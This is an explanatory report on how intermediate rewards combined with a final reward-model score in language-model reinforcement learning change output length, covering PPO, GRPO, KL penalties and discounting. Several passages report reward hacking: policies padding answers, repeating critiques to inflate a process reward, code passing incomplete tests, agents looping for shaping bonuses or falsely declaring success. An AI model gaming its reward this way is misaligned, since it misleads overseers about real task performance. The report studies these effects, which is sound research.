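# Combining intermediate rewards with a final reward-model score in language-model reinforcement learning, and the effect on output length

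## What rewards does a language model receive in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a number called a reward for how good the attempt was, and changes so that attempts like the better ones become more likely. Language-model developers use this method late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and they usually give the reward once, when the model has finished its answer. Many newer methods also give smaller rewards along the way, for a sentence, a reasoning step or a call to an outside tool, and combine these with the final reward. This can make answers longer or shorter than the developers intended, because each extra sentence or step is another chance to gain or lose reward.

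In this report, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The final score is the single reward for a complete output. An intermediate reward arrives earlier, for a stretch of output called a segment.

### Writing as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each position, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning methods for language models, describes this in the field's standard terms: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes only at the last state. When a model simply answers a question, nothing from outside intervenes between tokens, so each new state is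 the old text plus one token.

An output ends when the policy emits a special end-of-text token or when it reaches a length limit that developers set to keep computing costs down. At every position, the policy gives some probability to the end-of-text token, and training can raise or lower that probability as it can for any other token, so the policy learns how long to make its outputs. If the chance of stopping were 1 in 500 at every position, which is a simplification no real policy would match, outputs would average 500 tokens. Lowering the chance to 1 in 1,000 would double the average, even though the probability at each position would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

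In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to November 2026), Lambert warns that a policy that regularly hits the length limit produces cut-off answers, to which a learned scorer gives unpredictable scores. The usual remedy is to score only the outputs that reach the end-of-text token and give the rest a fixed penalty. Even a setup with a single final score may therefore include a small explicit reward for finishing within the limit.

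### Two sources of the final score

Most requests people make to a chatbot have no reference answer to grade against. To score responses anyway, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce those judgments. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical pair of answers to a prompt about which tree species live longest. The preferred answer names the bristlecone pine and gives an age of about 4,000 years, while the rejected one explains that many variables influence a tree's life. Ranking several answers at once can produce many such comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36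 pairs.

The training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, given the prompt. Training then minimises, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the answer that people chose scores well above the one they rejected, and it grows as that lead shrinks or reverses. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. Because only the difference between scores matters, Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. This causes no problem as long as each output receives exactly one score.

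The score arrives at the end for two reasons. First, people judged whole answers, so the training data contain no judgments of individual sentences or paragraphs. Second, the standard reward model is a language model adapted to convert its internal state at the last token into one number. A developer could give it half an answer and get a number back, but the training did not establish what the score for a partial answer should be.

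When a program can verify an answer, a correctness check replaces the reward model. For example, the policy might be asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts the result in an agreed format, and a few lines of code extract the result and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check runs the code against a set of tests, sometimes with partial credit for passing some of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, gained much of its ability from this kind of training. Like a reward model, the check scores the whole output, but it cannot rank two correct answers. Its advantage is that the reward does not depend on anyone's taste.

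### From rewards to updates

The return from a given token onward is the sum of all rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training robots and game-playing programs often requires it. Lambert reports that nearly everyone sets γ to 1 when training on human preferences, because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no good reason to give its opening words a smaller share. If γ were 0.99 per token, the first token of a 2,000-token answer would receive about two billionths of the final score. With γ at 1 and no intermediate rewards, the return at every token equals the final score. Lambert expects discounting may matter again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions with separate consequences.

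Training on returns alone is noisy. If every answer to an easy prompt scores between 7 and 9, every sampled answer gets a high score and training reinforces them all, the 7s only slightly less than the 9s. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the return the policy was expected to get. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an output or token did than expected. The update moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes the sampled token more probable, multiplied by the advantage, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. A baseline that depends only on the text before the token reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

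Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, learns its baseline. A second network, as large as the policy in the usual setup, predicts at each token the return still to come. In the simplest version the advantage is the actual return minus this prediction. Most implementations use a refinement that starts from the one-step surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the prediction, and then adds up the surprises from that token onward with geometrically shrinking weights. Suppose no reward arrives in mid-answer, but the prediction climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 over one line of a proof. The tokens in that line share a positive surprise of 0.3, even though the final score is still hundreds of tokens away. An intermediate reward enters the same formula directly, as rₜ. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20 per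 cent, in the direction the advantage calls for, further movement earns nothing until the policy has produced fresh samples.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, drops the second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, and correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. Every token in an output receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed.

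The way GRPO averages its loss affects output length, even without intermediate rewards. The standard version averages the loss over the tokens of each output before averaging over outputs, so a token in a short output carries more weight. Lambert works through a case with equal advantages in which each token of a four-token output receives a gradient of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token output receives 0.14. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and a policy can drift towards producing them. Several later variants change the averaging for this reason. Any measurement of how intermediate rewards affect length has to separate their effect from that of the averaging.

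### The penalty for drifting

Optimising hard against a reward model tends to ruin the text, so developers add a term that holds the policy near its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the sampled text. The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that Yin and colleagues give, the policy maximises on average

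r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, π₀ the frozen copy and β the strength of the penalty. Text that has become much more probable than it used to be costs the policy something.

The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. PPO implementations use this to split the penalty across tokens. The policy receives −β times the log-ratio at each token, plus the reward model's score at the last one. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes placing the score at the last token as the practice of existing open-source code, which must assign the score to some token because PPO uses a reward at every step. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats including the penalty in the reward as common practice, and notes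 that the reward then depends on the model being trained, so the same answer can receive a different reward later in training.

Ordinary training from human feedback therefore already combines a dense penalty, one with a value at every token, with a single final score. On average, the penalty at any position cannot be negative, because a KL divergence is never below zero, so each additional token tends to reduce the total reward slightly. If the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token and β is 0.05, the penalty totals 2 points for a 2,000-token answer and 0.2 for a 200-token answer. Whether 2 points matter depends on the spread of the reward model's scores.

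Not all training includes the penalty in the reward. GRPO normally puts it in the loss instead. Lambert notes that several projects that train reasoning models with correctness checks, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have dropped the penalty entirely. Early work on human feedback treated it as a standard restraint.

### Length bias and reward hacking

Length bias is a tendency of a reward, or of a model trained on it, to favour longer or shorter outputs regardless of quality. According to Lambert, training early chat models on human preferences lengthened their average response but only marginally improved their preference rankings. Longer output does not necessarily indicate length bias, however. Reasoning models trained on correctness checks also tend to write more as they improve, and the extra tokens accompany more correct answers.

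Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. If a call centre pays its staff per completed call, some will hang up on difficult customers. Similarly, a language model can raise its reward model's score by writing a confident, wordy answer that helps no more than a plain one, or by repeating rare tokens that happen to score well.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed this gap in a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces. They split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. At first both scores rose. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used to train the policy no longer carried over to the other. This method can detect errors specific to one reward model, but it would miss any that both share, such as a bias toward long answers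 if the people who made the comparisons preferred them.

Correctness checks are harder to fool, and Lambert considers models robust to this problem in mathematics and code. That seems right for a math problem with one answer, but less certain for programming, where incorrect code can pass an incomplete set of tests. Lambert's chapter on the subject also lists scoring functions among the things reinforcement learning exploits.

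### One number for two thousand tokens

Suppose a policy writes a 2,000-token solution that gets a final score of 0 because of a single wrong sign at token 900, while the rest is sound. The score does not separate the error from the sound parts, and GRPO lowers the probability of all 2,000 tokens by the same rule. Working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

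Uniform credit works better than this example suggests, because training averages over many outputs. If a phrase appears equally often in good and bad answers, training raises its probability as often as it lowers it, and the changes roughly cancel, though only over enough samples. Yin and colleagues make the standard complaint that giving a single reward at the end makes updates noisier and requires more outputs to learn the same thing. PPO's learned predictions should help by giving some tokens more credit than others, although Zhang notes that researchers still dispute how good those predictions are for language models.

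The difficulty grows with the length of the output. A solution to a grade-school mathematics problem takes around 500 tokens, according to Zhang, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. In one setup for repairing software, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the task fails, a bad tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of sensible ones after it.

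A segment's credit can be defined as the average difference in final score between answers that keep the segment and answers that replace it with an alternative, with the policy completing both many times from the same starting point. Zhang stresses that this difference depends on which alternatives are allowed and which policy writes the completions. Measuring credit this way takes a lot of computation. Sampling eight new continuations from every token of a 2,000-token answer would require 16,000 extra generations, before trying any alternatives. Most practical methods estimate credit instead, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

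## Where do intermediate rewards come from, and how are they joined to the final score?

Measuring a segment's credit directly takes too much compute for routine training, so developers use signals that need less. Six are common, and they measure different things, from whether a reasoning step is correct to whether a tool call has the right format. Most of them are combined with the final score in the same simple sum, which is then used to train the policy.

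### What the rewards measure

A process reward model is a language model trained to score individual reasoning steps. Developers insert a marker after each step and read a score there. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that each score depends only on the problem and the steps so far, so the model can score an unfinished solution. Developers trained early versions on labels that people assigned to each step. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning, cites PRM800K, a public collection of such labels.

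Human labels are expensive, so many newer process reward models learn from automatic ones. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program checks each final answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn the results into a label for the step. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, while the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Both labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, because a strong model can recover from a bad step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be less reliable than judgments by people or language models, although it helps to keep only the labels on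 which several methods agree.

The term "process reward model" is used for models that estimate either of two probabilities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for the probability that a step is correct, and notes that others use it for the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. A step that adds nothing can score well on both, because it contains no error and doesn't change the chance of success.

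Segment rewards can also be learned from comparisons between whole answers. Yin and colleagues start a new segment wherever the model from before reinforcement learning was unsure of the next token, on the theory that words inside a phrase are easier to predict than the start of the next phrase. Their reward model scores each segment, averages the scores, and is trained to give the answer people preferred a higher average. Because nobody labels individual segments, the segment scores are just the values that best fit the whole-answer preferences, and a high score for a phrase does not establish that people preferred the answer because of that phrase.

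A language model can also judge each turn. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CM2, in which a language model scores an agent against a checklist. A judge needs no step labels and can assess things that no program can check, but it adds computation at every turn, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

Developers can also compute rewards with rules, which takes fewer resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one reward for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags and another equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek added the language reward because the model mixed languages, and it slightly reduced performance. Both rules scored the complete output, but a developer can run similar rules at each turn, for example to reward a tool call with valid syntax. Such rules check form, so they can reward a valid but useless call. Ma and colleagues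 also object that developers must design new turn rewards by hand for each environment.

Ma and colleagues' own method measures progress. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others. Three automatic checks determine whether the agent succeeded, and they are rerun after every turn. The turn's reward is proportional to the change in the fraction of checks passed, so undoing earlier progress earns a negative reward. Other methods measure progress by the change in an estimate. Process advantage verifiers, which *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses as a baseline, reward a step partly for improving a second model's chance of finishing the problem. Information-gain methods reward changes in the policy's own beliefs. They can therefore reward a search that changes nothing in the environment,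 whereas the rerun checks give it zero reward.

Finally, developers can spread the final score over the output. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, which trains a reward model only on whether final answers were correct and derives step rewards from that model. PPO's prediction network already does something similar. *TPPO* (2026) shows that, with no intermediate rewards and no discounting, a token's true advantage equals the change it causes in the expected final score. Spreading the score estimates how much each token contributed to it, without adding a new judgment of quality.

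### The sum, and where its parts go

The usual way to combine the signals is to add them:

total reward = α × (sum of segment rewards) + final score − β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The weight α sets how much the segment rewards count, and the last term is the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form with a correctness check as the final score. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) uses a learned reward model as the final score and adds a second learned function with a weight of 0.3. Yin and colleagues have no separate final score, so the segment rewards are their only measure of quality.

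PPO training already applies a small KL penalty to every token and adds the final score at the last one. Gao and colleagues add each step's reward at the end of that step. The last token of each step therefore receives both a KL penalty and a step reward, and the last token of the output also receives the final score.

Yin and colleagues instead divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens, which leaves the total unchanged, and report better results. Ma and colleagues tried a related change, spreading each turn's progress reward gradually over the turn's tokens. Task completion fell by 8.3 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 9 billion, with almost no difference at 35 billion. Yin and colleagues' segments are phrases of at most about twenty tokens, while an agent's turn can contain a whole program.

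Suppose an output has four segments, the weight is 0.5 and the final score is 1.0. The returns below leave out the KL penalty and any discounting.

| Segment | Score | Score × 0.5 | Final score | Return from this segment onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.20 |

The first segment has the highest return, although its own score is the second lowest, because its return includes the rewards for everything that follows. The baseline has to correct for this. In PPO, the predicted return should also fall as fewer bonuses remain, so that subtracting it from the actual return shows how each segment compared with expectations.

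These four scores average 0.3 and together add 0.6 to the total. An output with 40 segments of the same average quality gets 6.0 from its segment scores, while the final score stays at 1.0, so the final score's share of the total falls from about 62 per cent to 14 per cent. A wrong answer with 40 segments therefore receives 6.0, more than the 1.6 for a correct answer with four. No fixed weight keeps the same balance at both lengths. For example, cutting the weight to 0.05 would reduce the contribution of the segment scores to 0.6 for the long output, but to only 0.06 for the short one.

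Real training can go much further than this. Gao and colleagues print an output that earned a return of 146.42 where a correct answer was worth 1. The weight on process rewards matters even in designs that don't add up step scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) values a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum, and combines this with a correctness check. When its researchers doubled the process rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at step 365, with a sharp drop in both reward and accuracy. Doubling the weight can therefore be enough to make training collapse, though one run is not enough to locate the safe limit.

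### Three places to join the signals

The simplest way to join intermediate rewards to the final score is to add them together before the training algorithm computes any advantage. DeepSeek combined its accuracy and format rewards this way, with equal weight. PPO can keep the timing of each bonus in such a sum, but standard GRPO loses it because all the tokens in an output share one advantage. The training signal therefore favours an output with good steps over the others in its group, but doesn't identify which steps were good.

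Developers can instead compute one advantage from the final scores and another from the intermediate rewards, normalise each separately and add the results. Each signal is then scaled by its own spread, so a large raw total in one does not automatically outweigh the other.

Ma and colleagues use a variant of this design. Their first term compares each attempt's total reward, including progress, with the totals of other attempts at the same task, and divides by the standard deviation. The second takes the return from each turn onward and subtracts the average over all turns in the group, without dividing. In the alarm example, attempt A reads the alarm list and declares the task finished. Attempt B reads the list, changes the time, turns off one alarm, and declares the task finished with the other alarm still on. Attempt C completes everything. Outcome-only GRPO would give A and B the same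 advantage, since both fail. The combined advantage is about −1.44 for both of A's turns, and −0.69, −0.69, −0.85 and −1.02 for B's four turns. Training therefore discourages B's useful work less than A's inaction, and discourages B's false declaration of success more than its earlier turns.

This timing seems to account for the benefit. AppWorld is a simulated set of phone and computer applications in which tests decide success. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 66.3 per cent of the standard test tasks after outcome-only GRPO. Adding final progress to each attempt's total gave 65.4 per cent, and also adding the turn-level term gave 71.5 per cent. The turn-level term gave corresponding gains of 3.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for the largest. The smaller gains are less certain because each method had only three training runs.

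The third place is a gate, which pays the intermediate rewards only if the final score is good enough:

total reward = final score + α × g × (sum of segment rewards)

Here g is 1 if the final score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the four-segment example, a correct answer still gets a reward of 1.6, but a wrong one with the same segment scores gets 0 instead of 0.6. The wrong 40-segment answer also drops from 6.0 to 0. The threshold is obvious when the final score comes from a correctness check, but the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the developer has to choose the threshold.

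However, the gate removes partial credit where it could help most, in groups where every attempt fails and the final scores give GRPO no learning signal. In Ma and colleagues' training, 54.9 per cent of such groups for the smallest model, and 38.6 per cent for the middle one, contained attempts that had made different amounts of progress. A gate would set all those differences to zero. It also doesn't stop a long correct answer from collecting more bonuses than a short one.

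### Distance from the final score

If the discount factor γ is below 1, the balance also depends on how far away each reward is. Suppose a 4,000-token output receives a final score of 1.0 and a weighted bonus of 0.1 at the end of each 100-token segment. Without discounting, the final score is worth ten times as much as the first bonus. Even with γ at 0.999, the first bonus is worth about 0.09 at the opening token and the final score about 0.018, so the first bonus counts nearly five times as much as the final score.

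The problem remains without a discount, because PPO's advantage estimate also reduces the weight of later rewards by a factor of λ per token. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) works out the effect in long chains of reasoning, where a reward on the last token is multiplied by λ to the power of its distance from the earlier token being credited. At λ = 0.95, a common setting for simulated robots and Atari games, a bonus ten tokens ahead keeps about 60 per cent of its value, a final score 100 tokens ahead keeps 0.6 per cent, and one 1,000 tokens ahead keeps almost nothing.

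In principle, PPO's prediction network makes up for this loss, because a good early step earns credit as soon as it raises the predicted score. *TPPO* shows that at λ = 0, the change in the prediction is the entire signal for any token before the end of the output. But this requires good predictions, and *SPPO* (2026) finds that one such network's predictions separate correct from incorrect solutions only near the end. One cause, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, is that developers often use the same decay to train the prediction network, so its targets for early tokens contain almost none of the final score either. The paper proposes setting λ to 1 when training that network and choosing the policy's λ separately.

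Recent work on long outputs supports the concern. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that lowering λ below 1 in ordinary PPO substantially worsened performance on long reasoning problems, and that PPO was also very sensitive to discounting. It proposes measuring delay by the information in the text instead of by the token count. With that change, a λ of 0.99 beat 1 on AIME 2025. This suggests that the harm comes from applying the decay at every token, however little the token contributes, and that some decay can still be useful.

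*SPPO* describes setting both γ and λ to 1 as standard for reasoning tasks with only a final reward, but *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) uses a γ of 1 and a λ of 0.95. If step bonuses are added to a setup like the latter, early tokens get a strong signal from the bonuses, but nearly all of their signal about the answer comes from the prediction network.

Ma and colleagues tested discounting with both kinds of reward present, applying the discount per turn, which is much milder than applying the same discount per token. Even so, lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 cut task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three model sizes. Under this discount, the first turn of a successful 10-turn attempt receives 63 per cent of the final reward, compared with 38 per cent for a successful 20-turn attempt. Shorter successes therefore got more credit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter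 models produced attempts 9 and 20 per cent shorter than those of models trained with outcome-only GRPO. Most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard tasks, which needed the extra steps. Discounting can therefore make outputs too short while giving nearby bonuses more influence.

One solution is to give each reward its own discount factor. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) modifies PPO's advantage estimate to do this and trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a correctness reward and a repetition penalty. The penalty worked best with a low discount factor, which applied it mainly to words near the repetition. The correctness reward needed a high discount factor. With a lower one, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer.

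### The case against intermediate rewards

DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1 and gave three reasons. A step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, DeepSeek argues that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole system. *DeepSeek-R1* presents these as lessons from failed attempts, without measurements, and says the failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It also says process reward models are good at choosing the best of several finished answers.

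The third reason also applies to final scores. DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models for reasoning problems, including those that score only the complete output. It used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that adding a process reward model's scores to a correctness check gave lower accuracy than the check alone. The process reward model gave credit for needless steps, and the policy produced more of them. Adding a learned score for the whole solution to the same check made little difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that this score provides no further useful information when the correctness of the answer is already known.

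*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different task. The policy wrote critiques of answers, and the process reward measured how closely they matched critiques written by people. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell and the outputs became far too long. The policy had learned to repeat the same critique. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

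Intermediate rewards can also fail to help. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on algebra and logic puzzles, about half of which lacked the information needed for a conclusion. The right response to an unsolvable algebra puzzle was "Unknown". After GRPO with a final reward based on correctness and length, all three models gave that response to every algebra puzzle and were right exactly half the time.

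Liu and colleagues tried many designs for intermediate rewards, which could give credit to a model that got partway but never reached a correct number. None of the designs gave a useful learning signal for any model or either type of puzzle. They divided the reasoning by sentences, line breaks or explicit step tags. The rewards came from a language-model judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the known ones, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. In some versions the reasoning tokens received only intermediate rewards and the answer tokens only the final reward, while in others the reasoning tokens received a weighted mixture of the two. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts did work. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the algebra puzzles from 50 to 99.3 per cent, though the largest model reached only 65.7 per cent.

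The result is hard to weigh because Liu and colleagues describe these trials in a short appendix without scores or training curves, and the largest model had only 3 billion parameters. Still, it is some evidence that unreliable learned scorers don't cause every failure. Comparing intermediate values with known ones is similar to Ma and colleagues' rerun checks, yet it failed here. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of designing a suitable reward for each step, and say that a plausible reward for algebra differed substantially from one for logic.

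## Why does a reward for each segment change the length of outputs?

After each segment, the policy either stops or writes another. When each segment has its own reward, stopping gives up the rewards for later segments. A policy trained on the sum of the segment rewards and the final score can therefore gain by writing more than the task needs if the segment rewards are positive, or less if they are negative, even when the final score does not depend on length.

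### When another segment pays

Suppose an output has K segments, each segment earns a weighted bonus of b on average, and outputs of that length get an average final score of R(K). Leaving out the KL penalty and any discounting, the return is

bK + R(K)

Going from K segments to K + 1 raises the return whenever

b + R(K + 1) − R(K) > 0

Without a reward b for each segment, adding a segment increases the total reward only if it raises the final score. If b is positive, adding a segment increases the total reward even when it lowers the final score, as long as the drop is smaller than b. If b is negative, adding a segment increases the total reward only if it raises the final score by more than the size of b.

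In a hypothetical task, the final score is highest at five segments and falls for shorter or longer outputs, following R(K) = 1 − 0.02(K − 5)², where K is the number of segments.

| Segments | Final score | Return with b = +0.08 | Return with b = −0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.16 | **0.68** |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| 5 | **1.00** | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
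| 7 | 0.92 | **1.48** | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 1.46 | 0.18 |

The best length is 5 with no bonus, 7 with a bonus of 0.08 and 3 with a bonus of −0.08. Moving from 5 to either 7 or 3 lowers the final score from 1.00 to 0.92, but the extra bonuses or avoided penalties outweigh that loss.

For this curve the best length is 5 + 25b. The multiplier of 25 depends on how sharply the final score falls away from its peak, and a gentler curve makes it larger. If the curve's coefficient were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the same bonus of 0.08 would move the best length from 5 segments to 25, where the final score would be only 0.2. A small bonus can therefore lower the final score most on tasks where a little extra length barely affects it.

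The extreme case is a final score that stops changing with length, which is common with correctness checks. Once a solution contains everything needed for the right answer, the check gives a score of 1 however much more working the policy adds before stating it. Any positive b, however small, then pushes the output towards the length limit. A negative b is useful on such problems because it favours the shortest solution that still gets the answer right. But on a problem the policy almost never solves, R(K) is close to 0 at every length, so with a negative b the policy does best by stopping immediately.

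Ordinary training updates can produce these shifts because the baseline doesn't remove them. Suppose GRPO samples four correct answers with 4, 5, 6 and 7 segments, and b is 0.08. Their returns are 1.32, 1.40, 1.48 and 1.56, with a mean of 1.44, so the two shorter answers get negative advantages even though they are just as correct. In PPO, the prediction network learns to include future bonuses in its predictions. If it predicts two more segments and a final score of 1, its predicted return is 1.16. An output that stops at that point with the right answer receives 1.00, which is 0.16 less than predicted, so the update makes the end-of-text token less probable there.

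### The zero point becomes a length incentive

Adding a constant c to every segment score adds cK to the return of an output with K segments, so a positive c rewards longer outputs. Adding a constant to every final score doesn't favor any length, because each output gets the same amount.

Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6, and the segment rewards have a weight of 0.2. The average weighted bonus is 0.12, which would lengthen the output in the example above by three segments on average. Subtracting the same constant from every score before applying the weight changes this effect but not the ranking of the steps. Subtracting 0.5 cuts the bonus to 0.02, which would lengthen the output by half a segment on average. Subtracting 0.7 makes the bonus −0.02, which would shorten it by the same amount.

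A developer can set this incentive unintentionally, through a choice that may look like an implementation detail. When a process reward model outputs the probability that a step is correct, using that probability as the reward gives every segment a bonus, because probabilities are never negative. Using the logarithm of the probability instead penalizes every segment, because that logarithm is never positive.

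### Loops and early exits in older systems

Researchers encountered the same incentives long before anyone trained language models this way. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received an extra reward for moving towards the goal but no matching penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not cancel when an agent returns to where it started. OpenAI later described an agent that also went in circles in a racing game, and suggested that a better reward function might prioritize finishing the race.

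The clearest analysis of the sign effect comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns a reward at every step for resembling the expert. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Both increase with D, so both give the highest reward to the actions that look most like the expert's.

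*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of the positive version in a toy problem with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A detour goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The discriminator's rewards are about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, close to 0 for the step back, and 0.477 for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, the direct route returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were below about 0.01.

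Kostrikov and colleagues separated the length incentive from the quality of the reward in an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward and whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent received no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly, because the score on this task depends mostly on how long the episode lasts. On a robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations to learn from.

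Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two effects survival bias and termination bias. To illustrate survival bias, they compare an agent that takes the last step to the goal with one that stays just short of it, alternating forever between an unrewarded step and a rewarded one. With discount factor γ, finishing earns one more reward, R, while alternating earns γR / (1 − γ²), which exceeds R once γ is above about 0.618 and is almost 50 times R at γ = 0.99.

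Termination bias appears when an episode can end in more than one way. In one of the grid worlds, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends as soon as it opens the blue door, even if the red door is still closed. With rewards that were always negative, agents learned poor policies in the worlds where an episode could end without reaching the goal. Where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, negative rewards worked even with an untrained discriminator, because the agent had to do the task to end the episode quickly. A language model is always in the harder kind of environment, because it can emit the end-of-text token at any point, whether or not it has given a good answer.

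Allowing rewards of both signs does not always prevent a bias in episode length. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and show that neither looping nor leaving early beats the expert's route if the discriminator always gives R to the expert's action and −R to any other. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found, with the same formula, that agents tended to end episodes early at the start of training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so nearly all its rewards are negative. The two findings are compatible because the proof assumes that the agent can earn positive rewards by acting like the expert, which an untrained agent can't yet do. So centring the scale on zero does not settle the sign of b, which also depends on how good the policy currently is. A language model trained with such a reward might shorten its outputs early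 on and lengthen them later.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to learn a reward for the time after an episode ends, which the usual methods implicitly set to zero. For a language model with a limit of N segments, a crude equivalent would be to give a reward of b for every unused segment. The bonuses would then total bN at any length, which would remove the incentive to change the length.

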